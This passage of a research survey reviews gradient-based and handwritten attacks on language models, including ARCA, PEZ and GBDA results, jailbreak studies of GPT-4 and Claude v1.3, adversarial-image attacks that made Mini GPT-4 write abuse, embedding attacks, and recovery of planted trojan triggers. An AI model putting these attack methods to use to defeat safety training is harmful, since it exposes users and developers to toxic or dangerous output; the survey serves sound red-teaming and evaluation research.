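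On pictures from the web, PEZ scored 0.697. CLIP Interrogator, a popular tool that combines a captioning model with a bank of more than 100,000 phrases, scored 0.707 using about 77 tokens and 0.539 when limited to eight. The simple method of rounding at every step scored 0.689, and its difference from PEZ was below 0.01 on all four picture collections that Wen and colleagues tested. Continuous prompts scored only 0.408, even though Stable Diffusion and the CLIP model used for the search share the component that reads text.

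Williams and colleagues later found that PEZ's prompts produced pictures closer to the originals than prompts from random search or from GCG, the attack that jailbroke chat models in July 2023. PRISM, which has a language model write and revise the prompts, did better still. A prompt that captures half of what is in a picture still gets a reasonable score on this task, but an attack that needs a model to begin its answer with one exact string fails unless the model produces the whole string.

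PEZ did succeed once as an attack. The image service Midjourney had banned a word to block copies of a famous copyrighted photograph, and PEZ found a prompt that reproduced the photograph without the word. But the filter only checked for banned words, so PEZ did not have to overcome a model's training to refuse.

#### Prompts for classification

Wen and colleagues also searched for ten tokens that would help GPT-2 Large classify text. Their accuracy table includes FluentPrompt, which also rounds at every step and adds random noise and a penalty for unnatural text.

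| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round at every step | 87.56 | 74.36 | 87.75 |
| FluentPrompt | 88.33 | 74.62 | 87.42 |
| PEZ | 88.12 | 77.06 | 87.70 |
| Continuous prompt | 93.35 | 92.76 | 94.65 |

PEZ had a clear lead only on news topics. Wen and colleagues label the first row a version of AutoPrompt, but it leaves out AutoPrompt's step of running the model on a shortlist of candidates, because they thought that step required too much computation. The table therefore doesn't show that PEZ beats the full AutoPrompt.

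On news topics, the continuous prompt scored almost 16 points higher than PEZ. Part of that gap may exist because some continuous prompts have no equivalent in text. A better search could have closed the rest, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. PEZ's prompts transferred between models, which continuous prompts cannot do. Prompts found on GPT-2 Large with a fluency penalty raised the accuracy of a model with 6.7 billion parameters on film reviews from 58.72% to 72.39%.

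Researchers still use PEZ and GBDA for comparison. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tries PEZ as an alternative to GCG, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) includes GBDA among the methods it compares.

### ARCA

ARCA stands for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent. Jones and colleagues designed it to find failures in a model before its release, including failures whose exact wording nobody has thought of in advance. The search therefore covers pairs, a prompt x and an output o, and a scoring function φ says how interesting a pair is. For example, φ might be high when the prompt looks French and the output looks English. The model also has to produce the output from the prompt, which gives the objective

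maximise, over x and o: φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. If the model gives the whole output a probability above one half, then each token in it must have a probability above one half at its turn. A model that always writes its most likely next token is then certain to write that output. Jones and colleagues found that much lower probabilities were often enough.

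ARCA changes one token at a time, in the prompt or in the output, while the rest stay fixed. Like AutoPrompt, it ranks the whole vocabulary with an estimate that takes little compute, runs the model on the top candidates and keeps the best, but it calculates the estimate differently.

#### The exact part and the estimated part

Suppose ARCA is choosing token i of the output, and v is a candidate. The log-probability of the output splits into two parts:

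log p(o | x) = log p(o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log p(oᵢ₊₁ … oₙ | x, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v)

The first part of the right-hand side measures how likely v is, given everything before it. The second part measures how likely the rest of the output is once v is in place. Jurafsky and Martin's example, with the prompt "so long and thanks for" and the output "all the", shows why the split helps. When ARCA chooses the first output token, one run of the model gives the probability of every candidate at that position (0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", and so on), so ARCA computes the first part exactly. The second part is the probability that "the" comes next, which depends on the candidate. It is 0.77 after "all", but finding it for every other candidate would take a separate run each time, so ARCA estimates it with a gradient.

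AutoPrompt relies on gradients throughout, but the gradient for an output token doesn't reflect how likely the token itself was. A model predicts each token before reading it, so an output token's embedding affects only the tokens that come later. For the last token of an output, the gradient of log p(o | x) is therefore zero.

#### Averaging gradients over random tokens

HotFlip and AutoPrompt compute the gradient at the token currently in the text. ARCA puts k randomly chosen tokens in that position instead, computes a gradient for each and averages them:

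estimate for v = e_v · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k) / k

Jones and colleagues averaged the gradients at 32 random tokens, which the model can process as one batch. In the toy example, the gradient at P is −4. Multiplying it by each token's location gives 0 for P, −14 for R and −20 for Q, so an attacker at P who relies on this estimate picks Q, the worst token. The gradients at R and Q are +3 and +6. Averaging all three gradients gives about +1.7, which predicts the lowest loss for P, then R, then Q. This ranking still has P and R in the wrong order, but it correctly puts Q last. If the program then runs the model on the top two tokens, it finds R with either estimate. But when it tests only 32 candidates from a vocabulary of about 50,000, a bad ranking can easily leave the good tokens off the shortlist.

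### Reversing GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones and colleagues tested ARCA mainly by reversing models, which meant fixing an output and searching for a prompt that leads to it. They used a GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion. The outputs were 992 short toxic comments from a public dataset of online discussions, of which 68 were one token long, 332 were two tokens and 592 were three. The prompts had two to eight tokens and could not share a token with the output, which ruled out simple copying. Each method made five attempts at each output.

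ARCA outperformed AutoPrompt and GBDA in almost every setting, and its relative lead was largest on longer outputs. On three-token outputs, all three methods succeeded less than half the time. GBDA succeeded less than 1% of the time on those outputs with GPT-2 and hardly ever found a working prompt for GPT-J.

Some of these outputs may be impossible to produce with any prompt of the allowed length. Jones and colleagues therefore also counted only the outputs for which at least one method had found a prompt at least once. They ran a second test with the names of the 100 US senators as outputs, once allowing any prompt and once allowing only lowercase prompts.

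| Test | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, three-token toxic comments, solved outputs only | 58% | 29% | 4% |
| GPT-2, senators, any prompt | 72% | 58% | 5% or less |
| GPT-2, senators, lowercase prompt | 55% | 30% | 5% or less |
| GPT-J, senators, any prompt | 58% | 50% | 5% or less |
| GPT-J, senators, lowercase prompt | 41% | 26% | 5% or less |

The 58% in the top row is an upper limit on ARCA's power rather than an estimate of it. The count leaves out every output that all three methods missed, even when a working prompt exists, and each omission of that kind makes the methods look more powerful than they are.

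ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt in these tests came entirely from averaging the gradients, because the exactly computed part plays no role in ranking the prompt tokens when the output is fixed. That part mattered when the output was free to change. In one test, both methods searched for a prompt with no toxic words that led to any toxic output. ARCA found such prompt-output pairs reliably at every length tried, and AutoPrompt never found one. The searches for French or German prompts with English outputs had the same pattern.

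The comparison was somewhat unfair to GBDA. Jones and colleagues tried six step sizes and ran eight copies in parallel, but at the end they kept only the most probable token at each position. Guo and colleagues had drawn up to 100 texts and tested them all, which gives the method more chances to find one that still works after rounding. GBDA did no better in a separate test, though. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) analysed a 2023 competition in which the organisers had trained a model to produce 100 particular strings in response to secret triggers, ten for each string. Competitors were given the strings and had to find prompts that produced them. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's output matched the strings, PEZ scored 0.052, GBDA 0.056 and ARCA 0.358. Because the organisers had planted the triggers, working prompts existed,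 and PEZ and GBDA scored low because they failed to find them. The winning team scored 0.987 with a tuned version of GCG.

ARCA's own tests were also easier than an attack on a chat model. The outputs in the toxic-comment test were at most three tokens long, and neither GPT-2 nor GPT-J had been trained to refuse requests. The attacker also controlled every token the model read before it began to write. Carlini and colleagues point out that even with this control, ARCA got GPT-2 to produce the toxic text in under 40% of attempts, if the count includes outputs that no method reached.

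## The older attacks fail on chat models, June 2023

In early 2023, most of the evidence about how well chat models withstood attack came from prompts that people wrote by hand. Paid testers had found that RLHF made large models harder to attack, but users on social media were jailbreaking ChatGPT.

### Paid testers and larger models

Red teaming means deliberately provoking a model to find its faults. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers to do it for the AI company Anthropic. The workers made 38,961 attempts, mostly conversations of one to four turns, on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions: a plain language model, a model with a prompt full of examples of good behaviour, a model that wrote sixteen answers and offered only the least harmful, and a model trained by RLHF.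 Larger RLHF models were harder to red-team, but the other versions showed no trend with size.

That result depends on how Ganguli and colleagues measured harm. They used scores from the model that had judged replies during RLHF training, which gave the RLHF models an advantage on the test, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The workers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size, but they were noisy. When four people judged the same conversations, their agreement scored 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Comparisons using automatic attacks in 2024 did not find the size trend either.

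Ganguli and colleagues found that their RLHF models still gave many harmful replies. The team's own staff got the RLHF model to misbehave by asking it to play a malicious character, an approach that did not appear in the crowdworkers' data. They also set automatically constructed inputs aside as "a different kind of attack". Their study therefore supports only the claim that RLHF makes a model harder for an ordinary person to provoke in a few turns. It provides no evidence about attacks by a program that can read the model's weights.

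### Jailbreaks written by hand

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested 30 jailbreaks, some collected and some written for the paper, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor, and Anthropic had described Claude v1.3 as "less susceptible to adversarial attacks".

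The first test used 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own red teaming. When Wei and colleagues sent the requests unchanged, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude none. For every request, at least one jailbreak worked on each model. On 317 further requests that the team had not looked at while designing its attacks, at least one jailbreak worked for 96% on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

Wei and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers train a model to be helpful as well as safe, and a prompt can make those aims conflict. Safety training also covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining, so a model may understand a request written in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. Researchers still use both explanations, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) bases its attacks on the second.

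Fixing jailbreaks as they appear can leave a model vulnerable to others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and the role-play jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4 failed every time on Claude, but other methods still worked.

By mid-2023, people had found inputs that defeated the safety training of two of the most heavily trained models in the world, without seeing the weights. These jailbreaks were weaker evidence about smaller models, because many of them relied on the target's abilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, withstood some of the more complex ones only because it could not understand them. The jailbreaks also did not show whether a short string of arbitrary tokens could defeat safety training. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights, and they left open whether an attacker with access could do better.

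### Testing the programs on a chat model

Carlini and colleagues posted their paper on 26 June 2023, days before *Jailbroken* appeared. To build a test case, they took a harmless conversation from Open Assistant, a public collection of exchanges between people and an assistant, and cut it off after some number of rounds. They chose a target of one to three tokens from the toxic comments that Jones and colleagues had used to test ARCA. The attack could set up to 30 tokens in the user's message, and it succeeded if the target appeared in the model's reply. The models always output the most likely next token, so each input had only one possible reply.

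Thirty tokens is a generous allowance, since Jones and colleagues had given ARCA between two and eight. The extra room came with a new restriction, however. A chat application wraps each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking, and the user cannot edit them. If X is the attacker's text, the model reads

P_pre, then X, then P_post

and writes its reply after P_post. P_pre holds the earlier conversation, and P_post ends with the marker that tells the model to begin its turn. The earlier tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J had no P_post.

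### What the fixed tokens change

Without a marker, an attacker can write the first half of a phrase and let the model finish it. Jones and colleagues used ARCA to search for prompts that would make GPT-2 write the names of US senators. One prompt it found was a misspelt "Florida governor", which GPT-2 completed with "Rick Scott", a former governor of the state. The prompt works because a name naturally follows a job title.

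If a marker comes between the two, the job title is a complete user message, and the model's next token has to start a reply. "Rick" is still possible, but so are "The", "Florida" and many other openings. A toxic target is even less likely, since hardly any reply to a harmless question starts with an insult. The attacker has to find tokens that change how the model begins its reply, even though several tokens in between always push it towards an ordinary opening.

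Later studies suggest that the markers also help models refuse. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) argues that they clearly separate the user's text from the model's, which helps safety training withstand attacks placed at the end of a prompt. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the reply marker again partway through a model's answer and examined the model's internal state. Harmful text was much easier to distinguish from harmless text at the marker tokens than at the surrounding ones. If models refuse this way, an attacker has to change what the model computes at tokens the attacker cannot edit. Both studies examined more recent models, and Vicuna's training may not have given its markers the same role.

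Carlini and colleagues consider the restriction realistic for chatbots, but they note that ARCA's original setting matches some products, such as code-completion tools.

### The results

Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2 and two newer models, LLaMA and Vicuna. They describe LLaMA, a language model from Meta, as having no explicit alignment, and Vicuna as a version of LLaMA tuned to prevent toxic output. They placed the attacker's tokens either before the user's question or after it, closer to the reply.

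| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after the question | GBDA, tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% ± 4 | 84% ± 3 | 16% ± 3 |
| LLaMA | 2% ± 1 | 61% ± 6 | 10% ± 1 |
| Vicuna | 6% ± 2 | 8% ± 2 | 1% ± 1 |

GBDA, which searches over blends of tokens, did a little worse on GPT-2 when its tokens came before the question, at 12%. ARCA, which swaps one token at a time, was far stronger in almost every case, but on Vicuna it failed more than 90% of the time, regardless of where its tokens were placed.

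Carlini and colleagues blame the marker for the low success rates, but their own GPT-2 figures do not fit. ARCA reached at least 67% with the marker, compared with under 40% without one in its original test. The 30-token allowance probably accounts for some of the improvement. Carlini and colleagues also do not mention the rule against copying that Jones and colleagues had applied. GPT-2 had not been trained on conversations, so the marker was just a few more characters of text. It probably matters much more to a model that has learned what it means.

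### The case that the tuning worked

Carlini sums up the more flattering explanation of the failures as "The alignment worked" in *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, the slides for a talk on this work. The last two rows of the table support that explanation well.

Vicuna began as a copy of LLaMA, with the same architecture and vocabulary, and it faced the same attack, with the same token allowance and kind of target. Both models had about 10¹³⁵ possible 30-token attacks, so the size of the search space cannot explain any difference between them. Yet when the attack tokens came after the question, ARCA's success rate fell from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna, and GBDA's fell from 10% to 1%. Both drops are much larger than the margins of error. A search method that was simply bad should have failed on LLaMA too. Carlini and colleagues accept that these results, taken alone, suggest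 that current alignment techniques are an effective defence against existing attacks, and then test how strong the attacks were.

The argument works only if ARCA was about as good at searching Vicuna as it was at searching LLaMA. An attack's success rate is the product of two numbers:

success rate = (share of targets that some allowed input can produce) × (power of the attack on those targets)

For LLaMA the product is 0.61, so each factor must be at least 0.61. If ARCA's power on Vicuna was also at least 0.61, then at most 0.08 / 0.61, or 13%, of the targets were still within reach, so the tuning had put most of the toxic outputs out of reach. But the table would look the same if every target was still within reach and ARCA's power had dropped to 0.08.

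Tuning on conversations could have made working inputs much harder for ARCA to find, even if they survived the tuning. It makes an ordinary reply more probable after the marker and a toxic opening less probable, so the search starts at a higher loss. The search then has to reduce the loss by more, using gradient estimates that are unreliable over long jumps.

When the attack tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded 2% of the time on LLaMA, against 67% on GPT-2. Alignment training cannot explain the failure on LLaMA, because no one had tuned that model to avoid toxic output. Vicuna, which had been tuned, was slightly easier to attack in this position than LLaMA. From these figures alone, one might conclude that tuning had made the model slightly less safe.

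### What "aligned" meant for Vicuna

The word "aligned" covered very different kinds of training in 2023. LMSYS built Vicuna from LLaMA, which its announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), describes as a base model, meaning one with no chat training. LMSYS fine-tuned it on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Training the 13-billion-parameter version took about a day and cost around $300. LMSYS used no RLHF and no human judgements about which replies were harmful. It filtered out some inappropriate conversations, but any refusal behaviour Vicuna had came mainly from imitating ChatGPT's replies.

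LMSYS warned in its announcement that it had not "sufficiently optimized" Vicuna to guarantee safety or reduce toxicity, and the public demo used a separate OpenAI filter to block inappropriate messages.

If LLaMA was a base model, tuning it into Vicuna also changed two things at once. The tuning taught the model to hold a conversation, and it passed on some of ChatGPT's refusals. Either change could have made a toxic opening less likely, and comparing these two models cannot separate the effects of the changes. A third model, tuned on ordinary conversations with all the refusals removed, would have helped to separate them.

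It is also unclear which Vicuna the team attacked. Their main text cites the LMSYS model, and their table labels it as instruction-tuned, but their appendix links to a Stability AI page about a different model, StableVicuna. Stability AI made StableVicuna by training Vicuna further, first on more example conversations and then with RLHF. The human preference data for RLHF included 160,800 labels from Anthropic on helpfulness and harmlessness. If Carlini and colleagues attacked StableVicuna, their results bear on RLHF, at least as a small project practised it in early 2023. If they attacked the original Vicuna, their results have little bearing on the RLHF models that Ganguli and colleagues had studied.

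In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) ran a newer attack on open chat models and compared them by alignment method. Models aligned only by fine-tuning on examples, including Vicuna, refused many harmful requests but were easy to break. Models trained on human preferences, with RLHF or a related method, were much harder to break. The original Vicuna therefore belonged to the weaker group, and ARCA's 8% greatly understated how easy it was to attack.

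### Two attacks and a list of words

Carlini and colleagues ran only two of the six older programs on chat models, leaving out HotFlip, universal triggers, AutoPrompt and PEZ. They omitted the first two on the grounds that ARCA "generalizes and dominates" them. Jones and colleagues had compared ARCA with AutoPrompt and GBDA, but not directly with HotFlip or universal triggers. The inference is still reasonable, since AutoPrompt builds on both and ARCA nearly always beat AutoPrompt. But all of those comparisons used GPT-2 and GPT-J with no marker after the prompt, and the method that performs best there might not perform best on a chat model.

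A weaker attack can still be useful because it may succeed on targets where a stronger one fails. In Wei and colleagues' first test, the best single jailbreak for Claude worked on 84% of requests, but at least one jailbreak worked on every request. The fairest summary of a set of attacks is therefore the share of targets on which at least one succeeds. Carlini and colleagues report separate rates for ARCA and GBDA, so the combined rate could be higher than either.

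The team counted a reply as toxic, and the attack as a success, if the chosen toxic text appeared anywhere in the reply. They read a sample of the replies and found that most were toxic, but in fewer than ten cases the rule looked doubtful. In one, Vicuna swore at the user, then explained that it was joking and offered to help. In another, it followed an abusive message with a note that such language was not appropriate. Such errors raise the measured success rate, so the attacks did slightly worse on Vicuna than that rate suggests.

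The choice of target had a larger effect in the opposite direction. ARCA and GBDA optimised for toxic text at the start of the reply, which Carlini and colleagues concede may be harder than steering the model towards toxic text a few sentences later. The two programs also never searched for a prompt that would make a model give harmful help, such as explaining how to commit a crime. Wei and colleagues counted any relevant answer to a harmful request as a failure, whatever its wording, and by that measure GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 failed nearly every time.

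## Testing the attacks on problems with known answers, June 2023

ARCA's 8% success rate on Vicuna is the share of toxic targets that some input could make the model produce, multiplied by the share of those for which ARCA finds such an input. Both shares are unknown. If an experimenter picks only targets that are certain to be reachable, the first share is 1 and the success rate equals the second. Carlini and colleagues built a set of text problems with only reachable targets, adapting an idea from two papers on image classifiers.

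### Planted and hidden solutions in image classifiers

Zimmermann and colleagues make a copy of a defended classifier that they know can be broken. They keep every layer except the last. Around one test picture they sample many slightly altered versions, some well inside the allowed limit on changes and some exactly at the limit, and they train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the original picture gets one label and every sampled picture at the limit gets the other, so each of those pictures is a successful attack. They then run the defence's original attack on the copy. They also record how often random guessing succeeds with about the same number of tries, because a test that guessing can pass is too easy.

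The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks broke the other two. A failed test means that the evaluation gives no reason to trust the defence, but it does not by itself prove that the defence is weak.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, leave the classifier unchanged and search for solutions that already exist. Searching all 3,072 values of a small colour image exhaustively is infeasible, so they allow changes along only one to six directions at a time and test points on a grid over those directions. With six directions and nine positions along each, the grid has at most 531,441 points. They then run a gradient attack restricted to the same directions and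 compare its results with those of the grid search.

On an undefended classifier, the gradient attack with ten restarts broke every picture that any method had broken. On k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that builds abrupt jumps into the network's calculations, a single run of the gradient attack broke 63% of the pictures that at least one method had broken, 20 restarts broke 91%, and the grid broke 95%. The gap between the grid and the gradient attack was widest in the six-direction slices, where the grid found every vulnerable picture and the gradient attack with 20 restarts found 83%. The defence had not removed these vulnerable inputs, but it had made them harder to find by following gradients.

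### Rare outputs in GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues followed the second approach. They had to work backwards, because if they had started with a toxic target, even brute force might not have found an input that produced it. They therefore dropped the requirement that the target be toxic:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia.
2. Put a sequence of N tokens in front of it, run the model and record what it writes next. Repeat this for every possible sequence, or for a million random ones if there are too many.
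3. Keep the pieces of text after which the model nearly always writes the same thing, but not quite always.
4. Make the least likely output the target.

The paper's example is the word "Barack". The model continues it with "Obama" after almost any preceding text, but if that text is "The first name [", the model will probably close the bracket instead. The attacker has to make the model write "]" after "Barack" by choosing only the tokens before "Barack". Any input that works counts as a pass, even if brute force didn't find it.

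The layout resembles a chat in that the attacker cannot edit the text between the attacker's tokens and the model's output. In a chat application, that text includes the marker.

The team built eight sets of problems, varying the length of the target and giving the attacker control of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. In every set, the target's prevalence, meaning the share of random sequences that produced it, was about one in a million. That still left many solutions. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, so about 10⁸⁸ of them would produce the target.

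The table shows the share of problems each attack solved, averaged over the sets. In the lower rows, the attacks could use two, five or ten times as many tokens as the problem originally allowed.

| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

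ARCA missed nearly nine problems in ten. With ten times the tokens, which meant up to 200, it still missed more than two thirds.

Brute force necessarily scores 100%, because the team used it to find the problems. A fresh random search would do worse. If exactly one sequence in a million works, a new sample of a million sequences contains at least one solution about 63% of the time. That is still far better than ARCA, but it takes a million runs of the model for each problem.

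ARCA and GBDA largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for, so Carlini and colleagues do not take the scores as a sign that the attacks are badly made. But they propose that any attack should at least pass tests like these before anyone relies on it to evaluate a chat model.

A chart in Carlini's slides labels its pass rates GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna, but according to the paper, the team generated its problems only on GPT-2 because brute force on the larger models would have taken too much compute.

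### How far a failure should move an opinion

These pass rates allow a rough estimate of the value of a failed attack. The illustrative calculation below is not from the paper.

Consider one target on one model. Let p be the probability, before the attack, that no input of the allowed length produces the target. Let w be the attack's power. If no solution exists, the attack always fails. If one exists, the attack fails with probability 1 − w. Bayes' rule then gives

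P(no solution, given a failure) = p / [ p + (1 − p)(1 − w) ]

Someone who starts undecided has p = 0.5. After ARCA fails, with w = 0.111, that probability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.889), or about 53%, so the failure barely changes their opinion. If an attack with 88% power failed, the probability would rise to 89%.

The starting estimate of p also matters. Two of the 22 image defences in the two studies by Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues survived, so a reader who knew that history might start at 10%.

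| Power of the attack | Belief that no solution exists, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (GBDA) | 51% | 10% |
| 11.1% (ARCA) | 53% | 11% |
| 30.6% (ARCA, ten times the tokens) | 59% | 14% |
| 88% (hypothetical) | 89% | 48% |

The formula assumes a single attempt. Ten independent attempts with 11.1% power each would all miss an existing solution only 31% of the time, so ten failures would raise the probability that no solution exists from 50% to 76%. But repeated runs of ARCA are unlikely to be independent, because if the gradient estimates are misleading around a target in one run, they will probably be misleading in the next run too.

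A more serious assumption, which there is good reason to doubt, is that ARCA had the same power on a chat model as on these problems. If its power on Vicuna was 0.111, its success rate of 8% implies that 0.08 / 0.111, or 72%, of the toxic targets were reachable, so the tuning had blocked only about a quarter of them. But the same calculation for LLaMA gives 0.61 / 0.111, or 550%, which is impossible. ARCA's power on LLaMA, with its tokens after the question, must have been at least 61%.

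So ARCA's power varies from one test to another. On GPT-2, it made the model produce 67% of the toxic targets when the attack's tokens came before the question, but it solved only 11% to 31% of the known-answer problems. The experiments differ in several ways, including the number of tokens, but the most likely reason for the gap is how the targets were chosen. The team picked known-answer targets that almost no input produces, while nobody had selected the toxic phrases that way.

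If power falls as solutions get rarer, tuning could have made ARCA worse at searching Vicuna by making successful inputs rarer. Some or all of the fall from 61% to 8% could then reflect lower power. Nobody knows how rare solutions were on Vicuna, so the 11% can't be assumed to apply there. Carlini and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is easier to attack, and that an attack that fails on it is unlikely to do better on an aligned model. If they are right, the 53% figure is too high.

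### Later tests of the same kind

The June 2023 test measured rarity crudely, because a target that turns up once in a million samples might have a true frequency several times higher or lower. Wu and Hilton (2024) measured it with far more computing in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tested three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight precisely defined sources of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words. For each combination of model and source, they ran the model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) and picked 256 output tokens with measured probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

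Each method could run the model only 65,536 (2¹⁶) times to estimate how often the output occurs. This is harder in one way than producing the output once, because the answer has to be a number. Two of the methods search for inputs that trigger the output, then correct their estimates for having searched. One of these uses token swaps taken from GCG, the attack that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. Another two methods fit a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model and extrapolate to the rare cases, without looking for a triggering input.

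The search methods generally gave better estimates. But Wu and Hilton point out that these methods are limited by the search itself, so when triggering inputs are too hard to find, the estimate is likely to be zero.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, for the rarest targets in the same setting, text search "often fails to find any triggering input". Parulekar and Liu instead search the model's internal activations, where the search can move in small steps towards the rare output. So in mid-2026, a gradient-guided text search with 65,536 runs could still miss outputs that random sampling had shown to occur. As in 2023, the models had no safety training and the targets were harmless.

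Researchers can create a problem with a known answer on an aligned model by planting a secret trigger in it during training. *Competition Report* (2024) covers a contest to recover such triggers.

### The same chat models, attacked through pictures

The known-answer tests showed that the attacks were weak, but not that Vicuna had adversarial prompts a stronger attack could find. To investigate this, Carlini and colleagues turned to models that accept pictures as well as text.

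They attacked Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, which are all open systems. In each, an image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, and another component converts those into the format of token embeddings. The language model reads them alongside the embeddings of the user's words. Every step from the pixels to the output is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and use projected gradient descent to alter the image.

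The attacks targeted the same collection of toxic phrases as the text experiments, and the conversations again came from Open Assistant. Each attack started from an image of random noise and ran for at most 500 steps, with no effective limit on how far the image could change, and all of them succeeded.

| System | Success rate | Average change to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 ± 0.36 |
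| Mini GPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 ± 1.45 |
| Mini GPT-4, RLHF | 100% | 2.71 ± 2.12 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 ± 0.17 |

The last column is the straight-line distance between the starting and final images, treating each pixel value as a coordinate. Carlini and colleagues consider these changes small and use them to show that the attacks were easy. They call LLaVA ten times as vulnerable as the others, though the averages in their table differ by a factor of three to five. Mini GPT-4 needed about as large a change with RLHF as without it, so there is no sign here that RLHF helped.

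The attacks also worked on requests outside the list of phrases. When a user asked Mini GPT-4 for a vile letter to a neighbour and included a picture of random pixels, the model wrote a polite complaint about noise. When the picture was adversarial, it wrote a page of abuse.

The Mini GPT-4 result bears most directly on the failures of ARCA and GBDA because Mini GPT-4's builders froze Vicuna's weights. The pictures therefore acted on an unmodified chat model, the kind that ARCA had failed to break more than 90% of the time. Tuning had not removed Vicuna's ability to produce toxic replies, and the right input values elicited them every time.

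### The conjecture, and the gap between embeddings and text

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might be able to make an aligned language model produce harmful output. They based this on two findings, that aligned models are easy to break through their embeddings and that existing text attacks miss solutions known to exist.

The weakness is in converting embeddings to text. An embedding that works may have no working text near it, as Khashabi and colleagues had shown with their prompts.

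In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how much control an attacker loses by choosing real tokens instead of changing embeddings directly. The target tokens were random, so the model's tendency to write fluent text did not help the attacker. Changing the embedding of one input token could dictate about 24 output tokens exactly on a model with 70 million parameters, and more than 100 on one with 1.4 billion. With real tokens, the attacker needed about eight input tokens for each output token on the smaller model, which makes text roughly 200 times weaker per position than embedding changes.

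Fort explains the difference by counting the bits an attacker controls. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 16 bits. The embedding in the smaller model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Per bit of control, the two attacks were equally effective to within a factor of two. On this account, text attacks exploit the same weakness as embedding attacks but control far fewer bits.

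That is mildly encouraging for the conjecture. In Fort's experiment, forcing four random output tokens half of the time took about 33 attack tokens. The toxic targets in the chat experiments were one to three tokens long and the attacker had 30 tokens, so at Fort's rate the attacker could just about have forced them. But that rate comes from a small model with no safety training and no marker before the reply. Fort's greedy text search also went through the positions in order, tested the whole vocabulary at each one and never went back, so a better search might need fewer tokens.

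Later work made embedding attacks look even stronger, which made them less informative about text attacks. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added a few freely adjustable embeddings after a harmful request to four open models with safety training: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard, each with seven billion parameters. They updated all the added embeddings at once and set no limit on their size. When they optimised a separate attack for each request, every model complied with every request at some point during the run, except in one Vicuna setting, where the rate was 99.4%. The attacks took an average of nine steps to make a model begin by agreeing, which Schwinn and colleagues put at about 10,000 times faster than comparable attacks on text.

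Their scoring was generous. A reply counted as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, and one success at any point in the run was enough. Counting only the first time the target reply appeared gave rates as low as 68.5%. These rates are still very high for models with quite different training. The chat version of Llama 2 had RLHF training and Vicuna did not. That difference mattered a lot in Meade and colleagues' text attacks, but embedding attacks broke both models.

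In the calculation above, evidence changes an opinion only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. An attack that succeeds on nearly every model, whether or not the model resists text attacks, can't show which models resist them. The picture attacks in June 2023 therefore showed that Vicuna could still produce toxic replies after tuning, but not whether any typed message could elicit them.

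*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack that adds no tokens to the attacker's request. It changes the embeddings of the words already there, by amounts so small that the visible text stays the same. Converting the changed embeddings back into text would return the original request, so the attack has no version that a user could type.

### Whether text can reach most outputs

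Handwritten jailbreaks had already shown that text can defeat safety training, but not whether a short string of tokens found by a program can.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) asked, in general, which outputs a short prompt can make a model produce. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a single token as the target, and searched for up to ten tokens that would make the model write the target when placed before the passage. The layout is the same as in the "Barack" problem, but nobody had checked beforehand that a solution existed.

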